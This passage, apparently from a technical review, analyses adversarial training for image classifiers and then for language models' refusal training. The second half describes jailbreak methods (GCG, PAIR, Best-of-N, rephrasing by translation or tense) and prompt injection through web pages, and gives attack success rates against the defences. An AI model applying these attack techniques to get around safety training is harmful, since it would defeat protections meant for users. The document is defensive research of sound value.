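The evidence from universal perturbations is less clear. Two runs against the same network can produce nearly orthogonal patterns, and fine-tuning used only ten, so an eleventh pattern computed against the *original* network might also have fooled the fine-tuned one fairly often. Without testing this, we can't tell how much of the 76.2% was due to the attacker's response to fine-tuning.

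### What stored sets still achieve

Retraining on a stored set can still protect against an attacker who has no access to the retrained model and must use examples made for other models. Offline training raised Fuzzy ARTMAP's robust accuracy on USPS from 44.62% to 58.95% under transferred attacks, even though the attacks came from a different kind of network. But on MNIST and EMNIST-Letters, where the undefended model already resisted transferred examples well, offline training made it less robust.

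Tramèr and colleagues designed ensemble adversarial training around this kind of protection. It combines original images, examples computed against the current model, and examples computed against other networks that they had trained beforehand and kept fixed. The model can't weaken the examples from the fixed networks, because those examples don't depend on its parameters.

By contrast, a model can learn to weaken a one-step attack computed against itself. On an ordinary ImageNet network, such an attack reached about 19% of the loss that an iterative attack achieved, compared with 7% on a network trained against the one-step attack.

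A network by Tramèr and colleagues won the first round of a defence competition at the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference. The attacks came from other teams that had no access to the network's parameters. Tramèr and colleagues then published the network, so later attackers could compute attacks directly against it.

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) argues that many real attackers are limited in this way, because mounting a strong direct attack takes considerable expertise. It presents a defence designed specifically against attacks transferred from publicly available models, tested with 24 such models and 11 attack algorithms. On ImageNet, the defended model's accuracy under the strongest transferred attack was 62%, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model, and it lost almost no accuracy on ordinary images. Preparing for known models makes sense if attackers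 can't study the defended one, but these figures don't show what would happen if an attacker obtained the defended model's parameters.

### Testing with a fresh attack

If attackers may be able to study the defended model, a test should include an attack computed against its final version. The test report should also name the model the attack targeted, because "unseen" is ambiguous. In *IPG* (2025), a paper on attacks that add an adversarial patch to part of an image, "unseen" refers to a new attack on the retrained model. Elsewhere it could mean new images, a new seed or another algorithm.

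The test also needs an undefended model at the same budget for comparison. Without one, the retrained logistic regression's balanced accuracy of 40.38% might look like partial protection, even though the undefended model scored 68.82%.

A fresh attack can be too weak, so Cairns and colleagues checked that PGD did at least as much damage as FGSM, that direct attacks did at least as much as transferred ones, and that accuracy fell smoothly as the budget grew.

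Goodfellow and colleagues' online FGSM training fails the second of these checks. Their trained network misclassified 19.6% of the FGSM examples made for the original network, compared with 17.9% of the FGSM examples made for the trained network itself.

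## Which training methods cope better, and what limits them?

Retraining on a stored set of adversarial examples fails against a fresh attack because the examples stay fixed while the model changes. Methods that cope better keep changing the examples during training, and differ mainly in which ones each update uses.

| Method | Adversarial examples in each update |
|---|---|
| Online PGD training | New ones for each image, computed against the current model |
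| Fictitious play | Universal perturbations from all earlier rounds |
| Universal adversarial training | The current version of one universal perturbation |
| Adversarial distributional training | Random draws from a distribution learned for each image |
| Regularised continual robust training | New ones for each image, from a growing list of attack types |

### Online PGD training

Online PGD training copes with differences between attack runs by trying to minimize the worst-case loss. If the highest cross-entropy loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause on an image is below 0.69, the model gives the correct label a probability above 50% for every allowed perturbation. No attack within the budget can then succeed against that model on that image, whatever the attack's random seed, its generator's epoch or the model it originally targeted.

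PGD only approximates M, but the approximation seems good, since Mądry and colleagues reached about the same loss from different random starts. Online training also attacks each image many times, so a later attack may find a weakness that an earlier one missed.

In an experiment directly relevant to AdvFoolGen, Dong and colleagues trained new generators against already trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, limiting perturbations to 8 on the 0–255 scale. A network trained only on PGD examples correctly classified 50.46% of the images from one kind of generator and 50.36% from another, about the same as under PGD itself (50.03%). The generators were somewhat weaker than PGD, since an undefended network correctly classified over 9% of their images and none of the PGD images. Even so, online training protected the network against generators it had not been trained on. AdvFoolGen has no perturbation limit,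 so this result may not extend to it.

The protection depends on a strong inner attack. If the attack used in training finds a loss far below M, training can lower that loss and leave M high. Dong and colleagues' FGSM-trained network classified 79.86% of images correctly under FGSM but only 0.12% under 20-step PGD. A defence that does well against PGD can still do worse against other attacks. Feature scattering, another defence they tested, scored 70.85% under 20-step PGD and 37.45% under an attack on the network's internal features.

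One-step training remains attractive because training with a multi-step attack takes about ten times as much computation. Its main danger is catastrophic overfitting, which can't be detected from accuracy on unaltered images. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* describes in detail a run in which that accuracy rose while accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%.

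*SORA* (2026) groups the main remedies into random starting points, step sizes that adapt during training, and starting points taken from past perturbations. Fine-tuning a pretrained network may also be safer than training from scratch. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), using FGSM to train a few layers added to a pretrained network was stable at budgets below 16. A network trained from scratch on the same photographs lost nearly all its robustness at a budget of 8, although its architecture was also different.

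### Current results of online training

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) builds on a method that adds millions of synthetic images to the training set. A diffusion model generates these images by removing noise step by step. For every image, real or synthetic, the program runs ten steps of PGD against the current classifier. The training loss, TRADES, combines the error on the original image with a penalty for predicting something different on the attacked version.

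Huang and colleagues add a second use of the diffusion model. They feed it a slightly noisy copy of each image and train the classifier so that its internal features for the attacked version resemble the diffusion model's features. The diffusion model stays fixed during training and is not used afterward.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, used the same kind of synthetic data with a larger network and much longer training. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks, and an image counts as correct only if the classifier resists all four.

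| Training | Synthetic images | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | None | 84.62 | 55.27 |
| PGD training with diffusion features | None | 89.18 | 57.71 |
| Synthetic data, vision transformer | 50 million | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| Same, with diffusion features | 50 million | 95.13 | 72.03 |
| Wu and colleagues' larger transformer | 50 million | 95.76 | 74.97 |

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 186 robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The highest result is 75.28%, up from the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 on a weaker test.

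Most of the improvement came from more images, not from a stronger training attack. Wu and colleagues trained one network for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures of real and synthetic images. Its accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.85% with only real images and 73.77% with 90% synthetic images. Online training already supplied new perturbations at every step, but it applied them to the same original images. Adding more images also reduces robust overfitting.

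### Fictitious play

A possible weakness of online training is that each update uses only the latest attack. In the earlier example with two weights, retraining on the latest set made the second weight alternate forever.

Keeping the old sets reduces this problem because their effects partly cancel. In that example, the second feature of class +1 averaged 0.1 in the original data, −0.4 in one adversarial set and 0.6 in the other. Suppose the defender repeatedly trains on all the sets so far with equal weight, attacks the resulting classifier and adds the new adversarial set. The feature averages −0.4 in the new set if its average over the earlier sets is positive, and 0.6 if that average is negative. After 100 sets, the overall average is within 0.005 of zero. A classifier whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1 would still switch, since even a tiny average favours one sign. If the weights could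 vary continuously and large ones were penalised, the second weight would shrink towards zero, which is the robust solution.

*Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to neural networks by adapting fictitious play, a 1951 method for solving games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In the original method, each player repeatedly finds the best response to the average of the opponent's past moves. Here, the attacker looks for a universal perturbation that raises the average loss of all past classifiers, and the defender trains a classifier on all past perturbed datasets. After training, the defender picks a stored classifier at random for each prediction.

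Storing every classifier takes too much memory, so Pérolat and colleagues kept only one:

1. Train the classifier for several thousand steps on the original images and on copies altered by each past perturbation.
2. Compute a new universal perturbation against this classifier.
3. Add the new perturbation to the collection and repeat.

Storing the past attacks takes little memory, because each universal perturbation takes up no more space than one image. But the original method's guarantee doesn't carry over to this version. The guarantee applies to the players' average behaviour in games with finitely many choices and exact best responses, whereas a network trained for a limited number of steps finds only an approximate best response.

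The training formula also gives most of the weight to old data. By the tenth round, the original images make up about 36% of the loss, the first perturbation about 18%, and the most recent one less than 1%. This should prevent sudden reversals, but it may also make the classifier slow to learn from a new attack.

After each round, Pérolat and colleagues tested the classifier on the newest universal perturbation before training on it, so the test measured more than the ability to recognise old perturbations. They plotted the accuracies but did not give the numbers. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16, the network trained with fictitious play was more accurate under attack than networks trained ordinarily or with online PGD, and the PGD-trained network showed no robustness. On CIFAR-100, with a budget of 8, accuracy under the new perturbation almost matched accuracy on unaltered images. They also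 used a budget of 24 on ImageNet.

The experiment doesn't show that keeping old perturbations caused the improvement. The PGD-trained network learned from a different perturbation for each image, and Pérolat and colleagues suggest that the large budget explains its failure. A direct test would compare fictitious play with training on only the latest universal perturbation. They considered that impractical because computing a new universal perturbation for every batch would have taken too long.

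### Universal adversarial training

In the same year, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, found a way to do this. Instead of computing each perturbation from scratch, they kept a single perturbation δ and updated it along with the model. The objective is

minimise over θ [ max over δ of the average of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ], with no pixel of δ larger than ε

This method uses a single perturbation δ, chosen to maximize the average loss over all images, whereas online PGD training maximizes the loss on each image with its own perturbation. For every batch, the program adds δ to the images and updates the model. It then moves each pixel of δ by ε in the direction that raises the batch's average loss, and clips anything beyond the budget.

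This takes about twice as long as ordinary training. A faster version computes the gradients for θ and δ in the same calculation and adds almost no time to ordinary training. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) on unaltered images and under a universal perturbation with a budget of 8, computed against the trained network.

| Training | No attack | New universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 9.2 |
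| FGSM for each image | 91.42 | 51.0 |
| PGD for each image | 87.25 | 86.1 |
| Universal | 93.5 | 91.8 |
| Universal, cheaper version | 93.5 | 86.1 |

The PGD-trained network lost only about one percentage point of accuracy under the universal attack, although it had never trained on one. PGD training already covers universal perturbations within the budget. Universal training was more accurate overall because it defends against a smaller set of attacks and gives up less accuracy on clean inputs.

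On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 10, a universally trained AlexNet (an early image network) kept 42.0% accuracy under a new perturbation, compared with 3.9% for an ordinary AlexNet. A version that needed less compute to train kept 28.3%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 56.4% for the ordinary network to 49.5% for the universally trained one and 48.4% for the lower-compute version.

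The shared perturbation δ is a poor record of past attacks. Each update moves a pixel by the full budget, so δ can reverse completely within two batches. Any lasting protection against earlier perturbations therefore has to be in the model's parameters. Small, frequent updates to the model probably help, as they did for Balcan and colleagues' linear classifier.

Nobody seems to have compared fictitious play and universal adversarial training on the same network and budget. Both are now mainly of historical interest on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, where current online training resists about three-quarters of attacks made separately for each image, which are harder to resist than universal ones. Online training has not clearly replaced them at the larger budgets both methods used on ImageNet, where the usual test for image-by-image attacks has a budget of only 4. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) describes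 recent one-step methods that use universal perturbations as starting points for the training attack.

### Adversarial distributional training

In 2020, Dong and colleagues trained classifiers on the distributions of perturbations that they learned for each image. Their objective is

minimise over θ the average over images of [ max over p of ( E[L(θ, x + δ, y)] + λ·H(p) ) ]

Here p is a distribution of perturbations within the budget, δ is a random draw from it, and H(p) = −E[ln p(δ)] is its entropy, which is higher when the distribution is more spread out. λ is the weight given to this entropy.

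Without the entropy term, the method reduces to ordinary adversarial training. Suppose only two perturbations are possible, with losses of 2.0 and 1.9. Always choosing the first gives the highest average loss. With λ = 0.1, the best distribution gives the first a probability of 73% and the second 27%, because the gain in entropy outweighs the small fall in average loss. If the second loss were only 1.0, the first perturbation would get almost all the probability. The entropy term therefore spreads training over perturbations that are nearly as harmful as the worst.

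In the main version, each pixel's change follows its own bell curve, squeezed into the allowed range. For each image, training adjusts the curves' centres and widths over seven steps, drawing five random perturbations at each step to estimate the gradient. It therefore takes about five times as long as PGD training with the same number of steps. Two faster versions train a generator to produce the distribution for any image.

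The measured gain was small but consistent. The table gives robust accuracy, the percentage of images that the network classified correctly under every attack in the test. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset and budget | PGD training | Distributional training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 48.26 | 50.56 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 | 24.49 | 27.13 |
| SVHN, 4 | 73.38 | 75.55 |

The faster versions reached 50.04% and 49.81% on CIFAR-10. A larger λ generally increased robustness up to a point, after which robustness fell.

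Dong and colleagues' method of training on varied perturbations seems to have made the network slightly more robust overall, without a special advantage against unfamiliar attacks. On CIFAR-10, the gain was 2.15 percentage points under 20-step PGD, 2.26 under a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, and 1.92 under the attack on internal features. Dong and colleagues argue that varied perturbations protect against attacks that the defender didn't use. If so, the gain should be largest on attacks that work differently from PGD, but it was about the same under all three attacks.

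Part of the gain also disappeared against a better baseline. When Dong and colleagues used early stopping and a better-chosen weight decay for both methods, the advantage under 100-step PGD fell from 2.29 points to 0.81. Synthetic data has since brought far larger improvements.

### Regularised continual robust training

All the methods so far assume that the defender knows which kinds of change an attacker can make. Dai and colleagues consider a defender who learns of new kinds over time. They first train a network online against one attack, then fine-tune it for ten epochs whenever another becomes known. To each training loss they add a penalty:

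λ · average over images of [ max over x′ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ]

where h(x) is the network's list of scores for image x, and x′ is any version of the image that the current attack allows. A single attack step approximates the maximum. The penalty targets the output distances in their bound on the gap between two attacks, but training reduces these distances only for attacks the defender knows. The bound gives no guarantee against an unknown attack that can still move the scores a long way.

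They started with a limit of 0.5 on the perturbation's overall length, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The table shows this first CIFAR-10 network's results, in per cent, against the known attack and three unseen ones.

| Test | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.17 | 89.43 |
| Limited length (known) | 69.70 | 69.84 |
| Slight warping of the image | 2.08 | 48.23 |
| Limited change to each pixel, budget 8 | 28.41 | 34.00 |
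| Changed colours | 44.94 | 65.46 |
| All four attacks | 1.24 | 31.27 |

An image passes the last test only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. The penalty greatly improved robustness to the unseen attacks, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.7 points and made training take about twice as long.

The penalty also reduced forgetting in the next stage. Fine-tuning on warped images alone lowered accuracy under the length-limited attack by 24 points without the penalty and by less than 8 with it. But when Dai and colleagues later fine-tuned on colour changes alone, accuracy under the same attack fell more with the penalty (7.6 points) than without it (4.1 points).

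Reusing old attacks during fine-tuning works better than training on only the newest one. The next table compares four ways of preparing a network for all four attacks. "Sampled" means each batch uses one known attack, with more frequent use of attacks the network performs worse against. "Worst" means the program tries every known attack on each image and trains on the most harmful result. The hours include all stages of training.

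| Method | Average over attacks | All four attacks | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, sampled, no penalty | 54.41 | 29.44 | 15.7 |
| Fine-tuning, sampled, penalty | 58.85 | 34.92 | 26.9 |
| Fine-tuning, worst, no penalty | 57.71 | 36.02 | 26.8 |
| From scratch, worst, no penalty | 54.18 | 37.44 | 61.1 |

With the sampled attacks, the penalty raised accuracy under all four attacks by 5.5 points. Fine-tuning on the worst attack without the penalty took about the same total time and did slightly better on that measure, but the penalised network had the highest average and kept more ordinary accuracy (87.62%, compared with 83.64%). On CIFAR-100 and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch did better than fine-tuning.

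Dai and colleagues also tried replacing the strongest allowed change in the penalty with random noise, which takes less computation. This helped against unseen attacks when they used it in the first stage, but in fine-tuning it often made the network less robust. Even in the first stage, one kind of noise cut accuracy under a known per-pixel attack from 50.98% to 40.59%.

The penalty gives only limited protection against a wide range of attacks. In a test with 12 kinds, including artificial snow and JPEG distortion, it raised the average accuracy of a network trained on length-limited attacks from 44.25% to 48.92%. The share of images the network classified correctly under all 12 rose from 0.1% to 5.94%. For a network trained on the per-pixel attack, the penalty lowered accuracy by more than two points on one of the unseen attacks, an artificial glitch effect.

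### Cost, accuracy and the choice of perturbations

The best robust models take far more computation to train than the early ones. Wu and colleagues trained their larger transformer for 10,000 epochs on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. At their reported speed, that would take about 43 hours of continuous training, even though the images are only 32 × 32 pixels. This estimate assumes an epoch of 50,000 images, the usual size for CIFAR-10.

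Robust models also remain less accurate on unaltered images. Where Bunzel could find an ordinary network with the same architecture, the robust version was on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, and 14 points less on CIFAR-100. The most robust CIFAR-10 model scored 93.6% on unaltered images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Extra data can hide this gap, because a robust model trained on millions of synthetic images may still beat an ordinary model trained without them.

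More computation may not remove the remaining errors. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fitted curves to results from CIFAR-10 models of different sizes and found that robust accuracy levels off well short of 100%. People also misclassified many of the attacked images that fooled the best model. For those images, the perturbation budget allows changes that can alter what a person sees, so a classifier that disagrees with the original label isn't necessarily wrong.

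The budget leaves out other harmful changes. A limit of 8/255 on each pixel value and a limit of 0.5 on overall length allow different attacks, since a perturbation of length 0.5 can change a single value by about 16 times the per-pixel limit. In results that Huang and colleagues collected, using a larger network and 50 million synthetic images instead of 20 million raised accuracy under the per-pixel attack from 67.31% to 70.69%. Under the length-limited attack, which neither network had trained on, accuracy fell from 70.25% to 69.78%. Wu and colleagues reached 86.06% under that attack with a network trained for it.

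None of these methods guarantees robustness to perturbations outside the chosen set. Even inside it, a high AutoAttack score means only that four strong attacks failed. Certified defences offer proofs of robustness, but only within the perturbation budget, and Huang and colleagues note that these defences are often slow to run or less robust in practice than adversarially trained models.

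## Does the same problem arise in language models?

The same problem arises in language models, and it is harder to contain there because a small perturbation budget around one sentence doesn't cover the other ways of saying the same thing. A model that has learned to refuse one set of attack prompts may still answer the same requests in different words.

### Teaching a model to refuse

A language model splits a prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. It writes its response one token at a time. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, and an attack is a search for prompts that get a harmful response anyway. The prompts found in one run of the attack are the adversarial set.

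Safety training for language models has a different goal from image classification, where an altered picture of a horse should still get the label "horse". *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety training tries to prevent harmful responses whatever the prompt, so an attack prompt doesn't have to keep the meaning of an original prompt.

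PGD changes pixels by tiny amounts, but words are discrete and can't be changed this way. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), a 2024 method, perturbs their embeddings instead. For each harmful request in the training data, CAT uses gradient steps to change the request's embeddings so that a stored harmful response becomes more likely. It then updates the model to make that response less likely and a refusal more likely, given the same embeddings.

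The perturbed embeddings usually match no real words, so it isn't obvious that training on them should help against attacks made of real text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation based on a much simpler model, a linear transformer trained on regression problems. The paper gives an upper bound on this model's error when the original inputs are attacked, and the bound falls as the embedding perturbations used in training grow.

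Even so, these perturbations cover few of the things people can write. For example, translating a request changes its tokens and usually how many there are, but perturbing the embeddings of existing tokens can't add or remove any. Allowing larger perturbations doesn't solve this. Hu and colleagues effectively removed the size limit and restricted only the number of gradient steps, to 20 or 40, but each search still followed a single path from a single request.

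### Two sources of error

Hu and colleagues want to minimise the population robust risk, which is the average worst-case loss over the true distribution of prompts and responses. In practice, training minimises the average over a finite dataset. They attribute the resulting error to a dataset that covers the true distribution poorly and an attack that fails to find the worst perturbation around each example. They argue that earlier methods addressed the attack but neglected the dataset's coverage.

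Poor coverage leaves a model open to data-specific prompts, which are natural pieces of text that tend to get harmful responses from many models because the models learned from much the same data. Translating a harmful request or changing its tense can be enough to get such a response. Model-specific prompts exploit the quirks of one network and seldom transfer to others. Because data-specific prompts often work across models, they can defeat a model that nobody has attacked directly, and recomputing attacks around the same few requests may never find them.

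### Varied prompts from a diffusion model

They designed distributional adversarial training (DAT) to reduce both errors. DAT adds new prompts, whereas Dong and colleagues' similarly named method learns a distribution of perturbations around each image.

An ordinary language model predicts a response from a prompt, but a diffusion language model learns the joint distribution of prompts and responses, so it can also propose prompts that fit a given response. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 candidate prompts for each behaviour in the training part of HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful behaviours. They tested the candidates on the model they wanted to defend, scored its answers with an automatic judge, and kept the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour, or 1,600 in total.

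One measure of the prompts' variety is the average cosine similarity between pairs of their sentence embeddings. This was 0.178 for the diffusion prompts, lower than for the prompts from two other attacks. A low average means that the prompts differ from each other, but they may still not cover what real attackers write.

The training objective is

minimise over θ the average over y and x of [ max over δ of ( log p(y | x + δ) − log p(r | x + δ) ) ] + λ · KL(p₀‖p)

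Here y is a harmful response, x is a prompt the diffusion model produced for it, δ is a perturbation of the embeddings and r is a refusal. The probabilities p come from the current model, with parameters θ, and p₀ from the model before this training. The KL term, computed on ordinary conversations, discourages the model from changing its behaviour there.

DAT combines a stored set of 1,600 prompts with online training. The prompts come from one round of generation and filtering against the undefended model and stay fixed, while the program recomputes the perturbations around them as the model changes.

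### The surrogate-fidelity theorem

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error from using the diffusion model as a surrogate, or stand-in, for the true distribution. Suppose the loss always lies between −M and M. Suppose also that the total variation distance between the surrogate's prompts for a harmful response and the prompts that really go with it is at most ε, averaged over harmful responses. Then

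| true robust risk − robust risk on the surrogate | ≤ 2Mε

For each response, the proof applies the usual total variation bound to the prompts, with a factor of 2M because the loss has that range. It then averages over responses. The result holds for any parameters, including those obtained by training the model to fit the surrogate.

The assumption about ε is very hard to check. Nobody knows the distribution of all the prompts that could go with a harmful response, and it's impossible to put an upper limit on total variation distance from samples without further assumptions. Hu and colleagues don't estimate ε. If it is close to 1, the theorem is almost uninformative, because two risks between −M and M can never differ by more than 2M. Values that high are plausible for long texts, where small differences in wording add up.

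The theorem also concerns a different distribution from the one Hu and colleagues trained on. Keeping 16 of every 1,000 candidates selects a region with about 1.6% of the diffusion model's probability, so the filtered and unfiltered distributions are about 0.98 apart. Even if the diffusion model matched real prompts perfectly, filtering would raise ε from zero to about 0.98. The bound also leaves out the error from training on only 1,600 prompts. It is a reason to want a generator that closely matches real prompts, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the models they trained.

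### Results and cost

They tested the models on 100 behaviours from another collection, JailbreakBench, with five attacks:

- GCG uses gradients to choose tokens.
- PAIR has a second language model revise the prompt repeatedly.
- Best-of-N tries 1,000 random alterations.
- Direct sampling puts the unaltered request to the model 1,000 times.
- The diffusion attack uses 1,024 prompts from a diffusion model.

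An attack succeeds on a behaviour if any of its attempts gets a harmful answer. The table gives success rates in per cent, so lower is better. Higher is better on XSTest, which measures how often a model answers harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. LAT perturbs a model's internal activations, circuit breakers redirect its internal representations of harmful content, and MixAT combines attacks on text with embedding perturbations.

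| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Diffusion | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
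| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| MixAT | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

DAT has by far the lowest success rate for "any attack", but nearly all of its advantage comes from the diffusion attack. On the other four attacks it does about as well as MixAT, and with 100 behaviours a gap of a few points may be due to chance.

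The diffusion attack is an easier test for DAT than for the other methods, because DAT trained on prompts from the same kind of generator. DAT faces a new run on new behaviours, while the other methods face a new kind of attack. Ding and colleagues' comparison of AdvFoolGen with other attacks had a similar imbalance. The figures do show that DAT's protection carries over to many behaviours outside its training set, though on Llama it still fails for about a third of the new behaviours. Hu and colleagues give translation and changes of tense as the main examples of poor coverage, but they don't test either.

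The version trained on diffusion prompts alone is the closest equivalent of fixed-set retraining, because it leaves out the embedding perturbations. It resists the familiar generator well but fails on 88% of behaviours under Best-of-N. This supports the claim that coverage and a strong search are both necessary.

Increasing the number of training prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 also helped, reducing the diffusion attack's success rate on Llama from 54% to 22%. (The main results give 32% for 16 prompts, perhaps because the settings differed.) Training on the 16 least effective candidates instead of the 16 most effective gave a success rate of 61%, so the number of prompts alone doesn't explain the improvement.

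DAT made the models refuse many more harmless questions. The XSTest score fell by about 20 points on Llama and 28 on Qwen. CAT and MixAT lowered Llama's score by similar amounts. The circuit-breaker score isn't comparable because training for that method included XSTest questions. DAT changed Llama's scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning by less than one point. On Qwen, DAT lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 86.2% to 81.6%, while MixAT left it unchanged.

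### New runs and new kinds of attack

Most studies test a defence on kinds of attack that it didn't train on, so their results don't separate the effect of changing the algorithm from the effect of any shift between runs. *Rapid Response* (2024) partly separates these by testing each defence on attack strategies it has seen and on unseen variants of them. Two later studies allow a similar comparison.

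*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) trained an attacker language model to write prompts, rewarding it when a classifier labeled a target model's response as harmful. The attacker was trained with a GFlowNet, a method meant to find many effective prompts instead of repeating the best one. The researchers then paired 1,024 of the prompts with refusals and fine-tuned the target on them.

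In a second version, they periodically fine-tuned the target on all the prompts found so far, each time resetting the attacker to its initial weights and running the same attack algorithm against the retrained model.

*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) changed the GFlowNet's training objective to make it more stable, which gives a related but different attack (S-GFN). The paper also tested Rainbow Teaming, which varies prompts across a fixed grid of topics and styles. The table shows the percentage of test prompts that got a harmful response from the fine-tuned model.

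| Study | Prompts used in fine-tuning | Test prompts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | GFlowNet | GFlowNet | 2.11 |
| Yun and colleagues | GFlowNet | GFlowNet restarted against retrained models | 28.14 |
| Kwon and colleagues | GFlowNet | GFlowNet | 4.69 |
| Kwon and colleagues | GFlowNet | S-GFN | 22.53 |
| Kwon and colleagues | Rainbow Teaming | Rainbow Teaming | 1.76 |
| Kwon and colleagues | Rainbow Teaming | S-GFN | 83.24 |

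The figures from Yun and colleagues are averages over four target models and three seeds. The restarted generator's prompts worked slightly less often than the original generator's against the undefended models (88.75% compared with 96.55%), so the gap after fine-tuning must come from differences between the two sets of prompts, not from a stronger generator. But the restarted generator attacked only models fine-tuned on its own earlier prompts, never the model in the final test, so a fresh attack on that model might have succeeded more often. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the random seed.

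Variety in the training prompts didn't guarantee protection. Kwon and colleagues grouped similar prompts and counted about 18 distinct successful attacks from the GFlowNet and 75 from another generator, Jailbreak-R1. Yet S-GFN succeeded on 56.25% of attempts against the model trained on Jailbreak-R1's prompts, and on 22.53% against the model trained on the GFlowNet's. This is probably because the GFlowNet's prompts are more like S-GFN's.

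Giving more weight to the hardest training prompts prepares a model for a different mixture of known prompts, but not directly for new ones. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains against the worst reweighting of the training set within a fixed KL divergence. On one model, this cut the average success rate of four attacks from 44.12% to 20.63%. But the KL divergence from the training set becomes infinite if the new distribution includes even one prompt from outside it, so any protection against new prompts has to come from generalisation.

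### Prompts from later months

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a detector, a separate model that flags attack prompts before they reach the main one, becomes less accurate over time. The dataset has about 3,900 attack prompts and 19,650 harmless ones covering ten months of 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of attacks at first, and its miss rate rose to 5.5% over the next nine months.

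Retraining the detector every week on its own predictions cut the share of missed attacks from about 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless prompts. Weekly retraining on correct labels did no better. Piet and colleagues attribute this to attacks changing slowly, and expect the approach to fail if a completely new technique appears.

The researchers assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, so the shift wasn't a response to it. About 3,000 of the attack prompts came from a simulation that used votes on a website to estimate which of 76 published techniques people would choose each day. Much of the measured shift therefore reflects changes in the popularity of those techniques.

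### Training against the current model

Some recent defences recompute text attacks during training. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train one model to play both attacker and defender. When they kept the defender fixed, the attacker converged on a few patterns. Training both roles together made the attacks 17.8% more diverse. They prove that if the two roles reached an equilibrium where neither could improve, the reward model would score the defender's response to every prompt as safe. They acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach.

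*Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also trains an attacker and a defender against each other. After the first round, the attacker succeeded 73% of the time against an existing defence. Further training of the defender reduced the attacker's success rate to 7%.

Chen and colleagues study prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. An earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, used fixed, simple attacks in training. It resisted attacks of that kind more than 90% of the time, but the strongest attacks adapted to it succeeded over 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues trained on much stronger attacks, each the best of 240 attempts, and also changed the training loss. Across three adaptive attacks, the highest success rate against their defence was 13.3%, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign.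 The stronger training attacks alone reduced the attack success rate by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the test.

They also released the attack prompts as a stored set. Training on this set without computing new attacks still made attacks 2.5 to 22.5 times less successful, whereas retraining the census classifiers on a stored set made them much worse than with no defence. One possible reason is that "ignore instructions in this part of the input" is a general rule that a language model can learn from examples.
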